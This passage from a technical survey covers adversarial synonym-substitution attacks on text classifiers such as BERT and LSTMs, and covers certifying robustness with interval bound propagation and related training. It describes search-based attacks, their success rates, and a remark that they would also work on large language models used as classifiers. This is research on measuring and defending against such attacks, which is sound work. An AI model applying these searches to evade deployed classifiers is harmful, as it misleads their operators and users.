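Here Q records how far the classifier's confidence fell in trials on that branch, N is the number of visits to the branch, and N′ is the number of visits to its parent. The first term favours branches that have already lowered the confidence, and the second favours branches the search has rarely tried. The constant α, set to 0.5, balances the two.

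The search then tries 1,000 random replacements on each new branch and passes the result back up the tree. La Malfa and colleagues record the largest fall in confidence rather than the average, which one effective replacement among hundreds of harmless ones would hardly change. They draw candidates from the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest words and filter them by part of speech. In one sports report, replacing "championship" with "wrestling" changed the label to world news. With unlimited trials, the search would eventually find any counterexample within its reach, but a real run stops much earlier.

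#### Comparing the searches

A fair comparison must allow every search the same replacements. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) did this for the genetic search and TextFooler, a popular greedy attack that ranks words by importance and replaces them in that order. The original TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic search. Under equal constraints on MR, the genetic search did slightly better, at 95.0% against 91.1%, so TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from looser limits on which words it could use. However, TextFooler ran the classifier only 77 times per text on average, against 3,226 for the genetic search.

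Yang and colleagues built a search that keeps several partly altered texts and looks ahead to find the most useful position to change next. On IMDB, it found counterexamples for 89.9% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, with only 4.5 replacements on average. TextFooler, using the same substitution sets, found them for 71.4%. So for the same classifier and neighbourhoods, accuracy under attack on these reviews is 10.1% with Yang and colleagues' search and 28.6% with TextFooler.

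The genetic search and plain enumeration would also work on a large language model used as a classifier, since neither needs access to the model's internals. The success rates above were measured on BERT and smaller networks, so they do not show how often a large language model would change its answer.

### What a search can miss

Huang and colleagues ran a search and also tried every variant, to measure how much the search missed. They trained small convolutional networks on SST and AG News, some with words as input and others with characters. They replaced words with PPDB synonyms, and characters with those on neighbouring keys to imitate typing errors. They allowed up to three changes per text on SST and two on AG News.

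The experiment compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which runs HotFlip during training and teaches the network to classify the altered texts correctly too. HotFlip was also the attack used in the test. The last column gives the exact robust accuracy, found by exhaustive search.

| Task | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, characters | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
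| SST, characters | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, words | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| SST, words | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| AG News, characters | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| AG News, characters | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |

For characters on SST, adversarial training raises HotFlip's estimate of the network's robustness from 36.5% to 74.9%, but the exact figure rises only from 10.3% to 25.8%. The gap between the two grows from 26 to 49 percentage points, probably because the network has learned to resist the kind of counterexample that HotFlip finds, while many others remain.

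At word level the gap is only about two points. Huang and colleagues link this to the size of the neighbourhoods, which on SST reach 5,136 texts for words and 1,436,026 for characters. Size is not the full explanation, because neighbourhoods on AG News reach 260,282 texts, yet the gap after adversarial training is still under four points.

The missed counterexamples involve ordinary changes. HotFlip failed to change the label of a sentence praising the kind of film that "hollywood too rarely provides", but replacing "provides" with "gives" changed it. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 variants with up to three typing errors, and writing "sern" for "seen" changed its label from negative to positive.

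Exhaustive search became infeasible at four character changes on SST and three on AG News. Beyond that point, a proof has to cover all the variants at once, for example with the intervals that Huang and colleagues use.

### How common counterexamples are

A single counterexample breaks local robustness, so Yang and colleagues also measure PR, the share of texts in the neighbourhood that the classifier labels correctly. PR equals 1 when the classifier is robust and correct, and 1 − PR is the share of texts that are counterexamples.

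Calculating PR exactly means counting the counterexamples, the hardest of the four tasks. An estimate needs only a random sample. Suppose that the estimate should be within t of the true value, with a probability of at most p that it is further off. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows that it is enough to draw more than

ln(2/p) / (2t²)

variants at random. For t = 0.025 and p = 0.005 this comes to 4,793, and the experiments used 5,000 per text. The size of the neighbourhood does not appear in the formula, so the cost is the same for a thousand variants as for 10³¹.

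Yang and colleagues let up to a quarter of the words change. For BERT on IMDB, the estimated PR was above 0.9 for 90.66% of the reviews, although their search had found counterexamples for 89.9%. On MR, the estimated PR was above 0.9 for 90.97% of the sentences with BERT and 79.22% with a recurrent network. Most neighbourhoods therefore contain counterexamples, but these usually make up only a small part of the neighbourhood. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is why such classifiers work well in practice, since ordinary writers choose among synonyms more or less at random.

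The explanation does not help against someone who deliberately searches for counterexamples, because even a small share of a huge neighbourhood is a large number of texts. A review with 10³¹ variants and a PR of 0.9 has 10³⁰ counterexamples.

### Whether the replacements keep the meaning

The substitution sets determine whether the original label is still right for every text in the neighbourhood. Chiang and Lee (2022) found in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that many of these sets contain few synonyms.

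WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", which fits when a travel agent recommends staying at home but not when a critic recommends a film. The PWWS attack takes synonyms from WordNet without checking which sense a word has in the text. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements in 4,140 of its counterexamples. Only 20.2% matched the original word's sense in the text, and 75.4% matched another of its senses.

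Nearest neighbours did no better. Among the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of a word, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. About 27 were none of these. When BERT filled in a blank, an average of 0.08 of its 30 suggestions were synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 were antonyms. These counts probably understate the number of synonyms, because a program decided which sense was meant and any near-synonym missing from WordNet counted as unrelated. The eight nearest neighbours that Jia and colleagues use may also include a higher proportion of synonyms than the nearest 30.

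A poor synonym can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. "Horrific" and "terrible" differ in meaning, but a review with either word is negative. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 of their counterexamples, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. Morris and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The genetic search averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28, both below the 4 that would mean "agree". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports a similar result from crowd workers for every attack it tested.

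The largest of these studies asked for labels. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original and altered reviews from nine word-level attacks. The participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. People also disagree about unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for a loss of about 17 points. The attacks differed widely:

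| Attack | Source of replacements | Altered texts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | BERT | 55.4% |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 71.1% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
| Faster genetic search of Jia and colleagues | Counter-fitted neighbours | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted neighbours | 85.9% |

Guessing between two labels would give 50%, so the first two attacks often left readers unable to tell what the reviewer thought. A language model suggests words that fit the context, and "good" and "bad" fit equally well into "the movie was …". For the two attacks with counter-fitted neighbours, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant. This is reassuring for the sets of Jia and colleagues, at least for film and service reviews, the only texts in the study.

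People in these studies mostly saw successful counterexamples, which are not typical of their neighbourhoods. A search looks for texts that change the label, and it can find them by changing the meaning. When the tree search of La Malfa and colleagues replaced "many" with "worst", the classifier's label for a review changed from positive to negative, and a human reader might have agreed. *Double Perturbation* (2021) provides some evidence of this selection. Human judges found that a synonym swap preserved the sentiment of 85% of ordinary test texts, but only 71% of texts that a search had constructed so that the swap would change the classifier's label. However, the constructed texts had already been changed in other ways, which may have made them harder to read.

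Replacements that change a text's meaning can make either result of a check misleading. An apparent counterexample may be a text that the classifier labelled correctly given its new meaning, and a certificate may guarantee a wrong label, as with the embedding errors of Casadio and colleagues.

Morris and colleagues tested how much of TextFooler's success depended on bad replacements. They used human judgements to set much stricter requirements for how similar the replacement word must be to the original word, and the altered sentence to the original sentence. They also added a grammar checker. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT. Yelp is a collection of business reviews.

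| Texts | Meaning preserved, before | Meaning preserved, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity mattered most. Removing it brought the attack's success rate on IMDB back up to 87.1%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 15.0%. Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar.

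Their figures support this for the searches they ran. A stricter limit also leaves fewer texts to search, and it may exclude good synonyms as well as bad ones. TextFooler's greedy search can miss counterexamples, so its failure to find any for the other 86% of IMDB reviews does not certify them as robust. On MR, though, the more thorough genetic search raised the attack success rate under the strict limits only from 10.6% to 12.0%.

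## Bounding every substitution at once with intervals

When a neighbourhood contains too many texts to try one by one, a proof has to cover them all in a single calculation. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this by computing lower and upper limits for every number inside the network that hold for every text in the neighbourhood. If the limits on the final scores guarantee that the original label always scores highest, no permitted combination of replacements can change it.

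Jia et al. and Huang et al. both applied IBP to word replacements in 2019. Both first enclose a finite set of word vectors in a continuous shape. Jia et al. use a box and let every word change at once, while Huang et al. use a simplex that accounts for a limit on the number of replacements.

### A box for each word

For each position i in the text x, Jia and colleagues look up the vectors of all words in the substitution set S(x, i). If φ(w)ⱼ is coordinate j of the vector for word w, the limits for that coordinate are

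lᵢⱼ = the minimum of φ(w)ⱼ over all w in S(x, i),

uᵢⱼ = the maximum of φ(w)ⱼ over all w in S(x, i).

These limits describe the smallest axis-aligned box that contains every word in the set. Each text in the neighbourhood takes one word from each set, so the boxes for all positions together contain every such text.

The calculation avoids enumerating every variant by treating each position separately. For a text of 100 words with four alternatives for each word, it uses only 500 word vectors to cover about 8 × 10⁶⁹ variants.

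In the toy classifier, let "good" in "the movie was good" change to "nice" or "fine". The vectors are (1, 1) for "good", (2, 0.2) for "nice" and (0.2, 1.2) for "fine", so the box runs from 0.2 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 1.2 in the second. Its lowest corner, (0.2, 0.2), combines the first coordinate of "fine" with the second of "nice", and no word has this vector. The score there is 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, so the check fails, although the three real texts all have positive scores of 1, 1.2 and 0.4.

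The box does at least leave out "movie", unlike the ball of radius 1 around "good".

### Carrying the limits through the network

A network is a chain of simple operations, and for each one IBP has a rule that computes limits on the output from limits on the inputs. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) sets out the first two rules below for image classifiers. Jia and colleagues added the other two, which many text classifiers need.

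| Operation | Lower limit of the output | Upper limit of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Low inputs for positive weights, high inputs for negative ones | High inputs for positive weights, low inputs for negative ones |
| Increasing function | The function's value at the lower input limit | The function's value at the upper input limit |
| Product of two values | The smallest product of their end points | The largest product of their end points |
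| Softmax | This input at its lowest, all others at their highest | This input at its highest, all others at their lowest |

Weighted sums make up most of the work in a network. Gowal and colleagues calculate their limits from the centre m = (l + u)/2 and the half-width r = (u − l)/2 of the input box. For the sum a · z + b, with fixed weights a and a constant b, the output has

centre a · m + b and half-width |a| · r,

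where |a| is the list of weights without their minus signs. The box around "good", "nice" and "fine" has centre (1.1, 0.7) and half-widths (0.9, 0.5). The toy score therefore has centre 1.1 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.8 and half-width 1.4, which gives limits of −0.6 and 2.2. A whole layer of such sums takes two matrix multiplications, one for the centres and one for the half-widths.

The second rule covers the functions that usually follow a weighted sum, including ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input to ReLU lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between 0 and 3.

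LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, multiply stored values by "gates" to control how much of them to keep. If one number lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the products of their end points are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result of multiplying them lies between −4 and 8.

The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Networks with attention use it to decide how much each word contributes. For scores z₁, …, zₘ, the weight of word c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of all the exp(zⱼ). Its upper limit is

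exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + the sum of exp(lⱼ) over all other words j).

Suppose there are three words and exp(zⱼ) lies between 1 and 2 for each. The largest possible weight is 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 1/2 and the smallest is 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 1/5. Each limit is exact for its own word, but the three upper limits add up to 1.5, while the actual weights must add up to 1. The bounds for later layers depend only on the separate limits, so they also cover the impossible case where all three weights are 1/2.

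### The test on the final scores

At the end of the network, every label y has a score with a lower limit l_y and an upper limit u_y. Let c be the label of the original text. IBP gives a certificate if

l_c > u_y for every other label y.

The original label then has the highest score even when its own score is as low as possible and every other score is as high as possible. If a network has only one score and the sign of that score determines the label, as in the toy classifier, the test is whether both limits have the same sign. Either way, a failed test leaves the check undecided.

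Gowal and colleagues lose less precision at this step by bounding the difference between two scores directly. They can do this when the last layer computes weighted sums, because the difference is then also a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. Suppose a single value h lies between 1 and 3, and the last layer gives the positive label a score of h and the negative label a score of 0.5h. Bounded separately, the scores range from 1 to 3 and from 0.5 to 1.5. The positive label's lowest score, 1, is below the negative label's highest, 1.5, so the test fails. But the difference is 0.5h, which is at least 0.5, so bounding it directly gives a certificate.

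### Transforming the words before taking limits

A similar change of order rescues the toy example. The score depends only on the sum of a word's coordinates, so one can add them up for each word before taking any limits. The sums are 2 for "good", 2.2 for "nice" and 1.4 for "fine", which gives an interval from 1.4 to 2.2. If "movie" may also change to "film", that position contributes between −0.2 and 0. The score of the whole text then lies between

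1.4 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.2 and 2.2 + 0 − 1 = 1.2.

The check now succeeds even when both words can change. The limits are exact, because "the film was fine" scores 0.2 and "the movie was nice" scores 1.2.

In a real network, no single sum contains everything that later layers need. Jia and colleagues therefore put every word vector through an extra layer that the network learns during training, and take limits only on its output:

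φ(w) = ReLU(g(φ_pre(w))).

Here φ_pre(w) is the fixed GloVe vector of the word w, g is a learned set of weighted sums, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer can rotate and stretch the space so that a box fits the words of a substitution set more closely. Because the layer handles each word separately, calculating the box still takes only one pass through each substitution set. After the network has combined several words, the same calculation would require considering combinations of replacements.

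To test whether the extra layer mattered, Jia and colleagues trained two other versions of the convolutional network against the IBP limits on IMDB reviews. One used the GloVe vectors directly, and the other kept the layer but computed the limits before it. Neither exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set, compared with 72.5% for the full method on a sample of the same set. About half of IMDB reviews are positive, so 52.2% is little better than giving every review the same label. The second version had the same layer as the full method, so its lower accuracy came from computing the limits before the layer instead of after it.

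Jia and colleagues also measured the width of the boxes relative to how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary. After training against the limits, the boxes around the transformed vectors were narrower than those around the GloVe vectors for 78.2% of the words that have neighbours. After ordinary training, this was true of only 54.5%, so an extra layer does little to shrink the boxes unless the model is trained against the limits.

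### A simplex for a limited number of changes

The box does not depend on the budget, the number of words that may change. Even if only one word may change, the boxes for all positions together contain the texts in which every word has changed. Huang and colleagues therefore build a shape from the texts with a single replacement.

Let x be the long vector of the original text, and let p₁, …, p_M be the vectors of the M texts that differ from it by one permitted replacement. For a budget of one word, the shape is the convex hull of x and all the pₘ. For a budget of δ words, Huang and colleagues stretch this hull around x, which moves each of the other corners to

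x + δ(pₘ − x).

The stretched hull contains every text with up to δ replacements. For example, "the film was fine" replaces "movie" with "film" and "good" with "fine", so its vector is x plus the two separate changes. When δ is 2, one corner of the stretched hull is x plus twice the first change, and another is x plus twice the second. The text's vector is halfway between these two corners, so it lies inside the hull. Similarly, a text with three replacements is the average of three corners of a hull stretched by three.

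The lowest value of a linear score over a convex hull always occurs at a corner, so the toy case needs only four calculations for each budget:

| Corner | Score at δ = 1 | Score at δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1 | 1 |
| "movie" to "film" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "good" to "nice" | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| "good" to "fine" | 0.4 | −0.2 |

With a budget of one word, the lowest score is 0.4, so the text gets a certificate. This limit is exact because every corner is a real text. With a budget of two words, the lowest score is −0.2, so the check is undecided, even though the worst real text, "the film was fine", scores 0.2. The −0.2 comes from the corner at (−0.6, 1.4), which lies beyond "fine", as if "good" had changed to "fine" twice.

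We can avoid such corners altogether when the bound is linear. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) go through the text word by word and record the lowest total for each number of replacements so far. This gives the exact minimum of 0.2 in the toy example.

Neither the box nor the simplex is always tighter. At δ = 1, the plain box around "good", "nice" and "fine" fails, but the simplex succeeds because the simplex has no corner at (0.2, 0.2). At δ = 2, the simplex fails, while the box succeeds if one adds up the coordinates first. The simplex's corners move outwards as the budget grows, while the box stays the same size, so the simplex is better suited to small budgets.

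In a real network, Huang and colleagues pass every corner of the simplex through the first layer and record each unit's lowest and highest values. These limits are exact for the whole simplex if the layer computes weighted sums followed by an increasing function. From the second layer on, the method uses the ordinary rules for boxes.

### What a check costs

After the first layer, a check takes about as much computation as running the network twice, once for the lower limits and once for the upper ones. A larger budget only moves the corners farther from the original text, so it adds no computation.

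IBP differs most from exhaustive search on typing errors. On SST, exhaustive search must run the whole network on up to 206 texts when one character may change, and on up to 1,436,026 when up to three may change. In both cases, IBP needs only the single-change texts as corners, and only the first layer processes them individually.

The calculation is also faster than a search for counterexamples. For one of their convolutional networks, Jia and colleagues computed the certificates for 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic search took more than 3 hours on the same reviews. That network had been specially trained, and for other networks the result of the calculation is usually "undecided".

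### Why the limits become too wide

Even when the first shape fits the words perfectly, the limits can become too wide as they pass through the network. Suppose that x and y each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes s = x + y and d = x − y, and the second layer adds them. The result is s + d = 2x, which lies between −2 and 2. IBP bounds s and d separately, each between −2 and 2, so it bounds their sum between −4 and 4. The sum can't reach 4, because s is 2 only when y is 1, and d is 2 only when y is −1.

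Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general formula for networks that consist only of weighted sums. Let W₁, …, W_L be the weight matrices of the layers and ε the half-widths of the input box. The half-widths of the output are

|W_L ⋯ W₁| ε for the smallest box that contains every possible output,

|W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε for IBP.

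The first formula sums the contributions before taking the absolute value, so contributions with opposite signs cancel, whereas the second takes absolute values first, so all the contributions add up. The two formulas agree if no weight is negative, but a network without negative weights can represent far fewer functions.

Mao and colleagues call the first half-width divided by the second the tightness. It is 1 when IBP is exact and 0.5 in the example with s and d. For a two-layer network with random weights, such as an untrained one, the tightness shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of hidden units. With 500 units it is about 0.056, so the limits are about 18 times too wide. Adding layers widens the limits further. By their formula, the tightness of a six-layer network at this width is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002, so the limits are more than 5,000 times too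 wide.

Adversarial training does not necessarily make the IBP limits tight. Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 for a small image classifier after adversarial training, compared with 0.803 after training against the IBP limits. When the limits are too wide, IBP can fail to verify a classifier that is robust. In a small example from the same work, the wrong label's score stays at least 0.3 below the right one's throughout the neighbourhood, but the IBP limits allow it to be 0.6 higher.

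The intervals also widen from layer to layer. Each new width is a sum of the previous widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that the widths therefore compound multiplicatively with depth. A wide interval isn't necessarily loose, since the true range of a value can grow too. But a certificate needs the final interval to be narrower than the margin, and in a deep network both loose bounds and growing ranges make this harder to achieve.

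#### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same layer at every word, so a 200-word review requires a chain of 200 steps. Jia and colleagues suggest that this is why their LSTMs did worse under IBP than their other networks.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, show how bad the effect can be with a state of two numbers. At each step, the network rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it to about 85% of its length and adds a new input of size at most ε. Because of the shrinking, the true state never has a length above about 4.7ε. But a rotated box no longer has sides parallel to the axes, and IBP has to put a larger box around it. This is called the wrapping effect. The half-width after t steps is

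2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1),

which comes to about 23,000ε after 50 steps.

Something similar happens in trained networks. Xie and Alanwar let the vector of a single word vary and measured the largest region that IBP could certify. For LSTMs and GRUs, a simpler kind of gated network, they used IMDB reviews preceded by neutral text. Compared with a word next to the end, a word 16 steps further back had a typical certified radius about a ten-thousandth as large, or smaller. At 128 or more words from the end, IBP certified no radius at all. On a typical text, the true effect of a change faded over time while the intervals grew.

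A network that reads words in order can avoid this growth. In Mamba and some related designs, each step multiplies each number in the state only by its own factor between 0 and 1. This does not rotate the state, and the recurrence adds no looseness beyond what arises in computing the factors and inputs. In ten such networks, lengthening the text before a review from 256 to 4,096 words hardly changed how loose the limits were.

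The IBP bounds were very loose at every length, however. For tiny changes to the word vectors, IBP overstated the possible loss of margin by a factor of 508 to 178,000, depending on the network. None of these conventionally trained networks obtained any certificates for synonym replacement. Their robust accuracy is known only to lie between 0% and about 50%, the upper limit found by searching for counterexamples.

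### Certificates for ordinary networks

Jia and colleagues obtained similar results in 2019 for networks trained only in the ordinary way. The table compares the share of texts that each network still classified correctly after the genetic search with the share that IBP could certify. The bag-of-words networks add up or average the word vectors, so word order doesn't affect their output.

| Texts | Network | Correct after genetic search | Certified by IBP |
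|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Bag of words | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| IMDB | Convolutional | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| SNLI | Bag of words | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI | Attention | 40.3% | 1.4% |

On IMDB, loose bounds explain only a small part of the result. The search found counterexamples for most reviews, and no method can certify those, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 9.6% for the bag-of-words network. On SNLI, about 38% of the texts remain undecided for each network.

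Xu and colleagues provide clearer evidence that certification can fail because of the limits themselves. They trained a Transformer, the type of network on which BERT is based, to classify SST sentences in the ordinary way. Its clean accuracy was 82.0%, but IBP certified only 0.6% of the sentences. A tighter method certified 38.7% for the same network with up to six replacements. At least 38% of the sentences therefore had no counterexample within six replacements, but IBP did not certify them.

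The IBP figure was 0.6% for every budget from one word to six, for both the Transformer and an LSTM. This is expected, because the box covers all replacements at once whatever the budget. A certificate from such a box is therefore valid for every budget, but the box cannot certify a network that is robust only to a single replacement.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no result for IBP on BERT because the interval grew exponentially with the number of layers and became too wide to use. Huang and colleagues had already named depth as a limitation of their experiments, which used networks with only a few layers.

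### Bringing synonyms closer together

The limits also depend on how far apart the permitted words are in the embedding. If synonyms have distant vectors, the first box or simplex is large before the network processes it. Huang and colleagues suspected that this was one reason the limits were loose, and tested it by replacing the GloVe vectors in their classifier with counter-fitted ones.

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, introduced the method to separate opposites that lie close together in ordinary embeddings, such as "expensive" from "cheaper" and "inexpensive". It adjusts the vectors to reduce a total penalty with three parts:

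- a penalty for each pair of antonyms whose vectors are less than a right angle apart
- a penalty for each pair of synonyms whose vectors point in different directions
- a penalty for each pair of words that were close together in the original embedding and have moved apart

The third part preserves the embedding's existing information about other words. Mrkšić and colleagues used 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs, and the adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were no longer among the nearest neighbours of "expensive".

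With counter-fitted vectors, IBP could verify up to 33.2 percentage points more of the SST sentences, with the largest gain for a network with ordinary training and a budget of one word. The synonyms for counter-fitting came from PPDB, which Huang and colleagues also used to build their substitution sets, so counter-fitting pulled together many of the words that the simplex has to enclose.

In experiments by La Malfa and colleagues, counter-fitting barely changed the certified radius for 50-dimensional GloVe vectors. It may still help, because it shortens the distance between a word and its synonyms.

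In the experiment, the limits became tighter, and accuracy under attack and exact robust accuracy also rose, so the networks themselves had become more robust to synonyms. The tradeoff was a slight drop in clean accuracy.

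## Training classifiers whose decisions can be certified

IBP certifies almost none of an ordinarily trained network's decisions, because both the network is fragile and the bounds are loose. Both problems depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce them. Jia and colleagues therefore trained text classifiers with a loss computed from the IBP bounds, as Gowal and colleagues had done for image classifiers.

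### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. IBP supplies an upper bound on the loss over the whole neighbourhood. To obtain it, one sets the correct label's score to its lower limit and every other score to its upper limit, then calculates the loss from these scores. Jia and colleagues minimise a weighted sum over all training texts:

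(1 − κ) · loss on the original text + κ · upper bound on the loss in the neighbourhood.

The weight κ can range from 0, which gives ordinary training, to 1. The highest value used was 0.8 for IMDB and 0.5 for SNLI. Standard gradient methods can minimise the whole sum, because the IBP rules are simple calculations like those in the network. Each pass through the training data takes two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

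A common loss for a positive text with score s is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). In the toy classifier, "the movie was good" scores 1, so its loss is 0.31. If "nice" and "fine" may replace "good", the lowest score in the box is −0.6, so the upper bound on the loss is 1.04. With a weight of κ = 0.8 on the bound, the objective is 0.2 × 0.31 + 0.8 × 1.04 = 0.89.

Training usually works better if the boxes start small. Jia and colleagues scale each box towards the original word by a factor ε:

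new lower limit = φ(x) − ε(φ(x) − l), new upper limit = φ(x) + ε(u − φ(x)).

Here φ(x) is one coordinate of the original word's vector, and l and u are the limits of the full box. The factor ε rises from 0 to 1 over the first 20 to 50 passes through the training data, and κ rises with it. At ε = 0.5, the toy box runs from 0.6 to 1.5 in the first coordinate and from 0.6 to 1.1 in the second. Its lowest score is 0.2, so the check succeeds, but this is not a certificate, because certificates always use the full box and this smaller one does not yet contain "nice" or "fine".

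Using full-size boxes from the start, while still raising κ gradually, cut certified accuracy on a development sample from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network and from 62.5% to 43.7% for the LSTM. When κ also had its final value from the start, the convolutional network reached 65.3% and the LSTM 62.0%, so only the convolutional network needed the boxes to grow gradually.

### Why training tightens the limits

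The upper bound equals the true worst loss in the neighbourhood plus an excess due to loose limits. Training can lower this bound by making the network more robust or by reducing the excess.

In the earlier example, IBP gives limits twice as wide as the exact ones for a network that adds x + y and x − y, but gives the exact limits for a network that computes 2x directly. Both networks compute the same function and have the same ordinary loss, but the second can have a lower upper bound on its worst-case loss. Training against the bound therefore favours networks that IBP can analyse well.

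The extra layer that transforms the word vectors before IBP takes any limits gives training another way to shrink the boxes.

### Results on film reviews and sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues compared IBP training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds four random variants of each training text and gives them the same label as the original. They did not try adversarial training, because a search at every training step would have been too slow. They tested on 1,000 random IMDB reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test examples. Each cell below gives accuracy after the genetic search, followed by certified accuracy.

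| Texts | Network | Ordinary | Augmentation | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Bag of words | 9.6% / 0.8% | 34.6% / 3.5% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
| IMDB | Convolutional | 7.9% / 0.1% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 6.9% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |
| SNLI | Bag of words | 40.5% / 2.3% | 68.5% / 7.7% | 75.0% / 72.7% |
| SNLI | Attention | 40.3% / 1.4% | 70.8% / 1.4% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

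With IBP training, the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy are at most 2.3 points apart. For the attention network trained with augmentation, robust accuracy could be anywhere between 1.4% and 70.8%.

Augmentation raises accuracy after the genetic search by 25 to 31 points on both collections. It then trails IBP training by only about 3 to 7 points on SNLI, but by 32 to 40 points on IMDB. The gap is probably larger on IMDB because long reviews have far more variants, so four random ones are unlikely to include the most harmful combinations.

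Huang and colleagues also found an advantage for IBP training when they measured robust accuracy by exhaustive search. Their character-level network for SST had 73.1% robust accuracy after IBP training, compared with 25.8% after adversarial training.

#### The remaining errors

Jia and colleagues examined development reviews that the convolutional networks classified correctly until the genetic search altered them. Before the alteration, the IBP-trained network had given the correct label a probability above 70% in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% after ordinary training and 87% after augmentation. The networks trained in those other two ways therefore failed mostly on reviews they had classified with confidence.

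Against the IBP-trained network, the search almost always failed, and when it succeeded, it needed only a couple of replacements. Against the ordinary network, it could also succeed by combining many replacements. In one review it changed 15 words, including those that turned "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky".

The LSTM had the lowest certified accuracy on IMDB, so Jia and colleagues tested whether IBP training prevents an LSTM from retaining information about earlier words. The task was to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while every word between them could change to any other word in the vocabulary. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 sequences. However, the training sequences had only 3 to 10 words, far fewer than a film review, and the network needed 50 passes of ordinary training before the certified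 objective worked.

#### Words that cannot change

A network can also gain certificates by relying on words that have no permitted replacements. Words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors have none, so Jia and colleagues deleted them from the IMDB reviews. They considered reliance on such words a valid way to raise certified accuracy but a poor general strategy for robustness. The deletion solves only part of the problem, because 24,389 words inside the vocabulary have no neighbours either.

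### Moving synonyms closer together during training

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, train the word vectors themselves to make the boxes smaller. Their method is called EIBC, short for Embedding Interval Bound Constraint. For each coordinate, it takes the distance from a word x to its furthest synonym, then adds these distances:

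d(x) = Σⱼ max |φ(x)ⱼ − φ(x′)ⱼ|, with the maximum over all synonyms x′ of x.

In the toy example, "nice" differs from "good" by 1 and 0.8 in the two coordinates, and "fine" differs from it by 0.8 and 0.2. The largest differences in the two coordinates are 1 and 0.8, so d = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed network weights, the largest such distances in a text limit how wide the intervals for the final scores can be.

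Moving "nice" and "fine" halfway towards "good" puts them at (1.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.1) and reduces d to 0.9. The new box is the same as the earlier one at ε = 0.5, but now both synonyms lie inside it. The lowest score in the box is 0.2, so the certificate covers all three words.

Pulling synonyms together has a side effect, because chains of synonyms connect words with different meanings. EIBC therefore also pushes each word away from M words drawn at random from the vocabulary. It minimises

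d(x) − (1/M) Σ min(distance from x to a random word, α) + α,

where the sum covers the M random words. The distance is the sum of the coordinate differences. Once it exceeds α, which is 10 in the main experiments, moving the words further apart brings no benefit. A low α leaves all words close together and reduces clean accuracy. A high α leaves the boxes wide and reduces certified accuracy.

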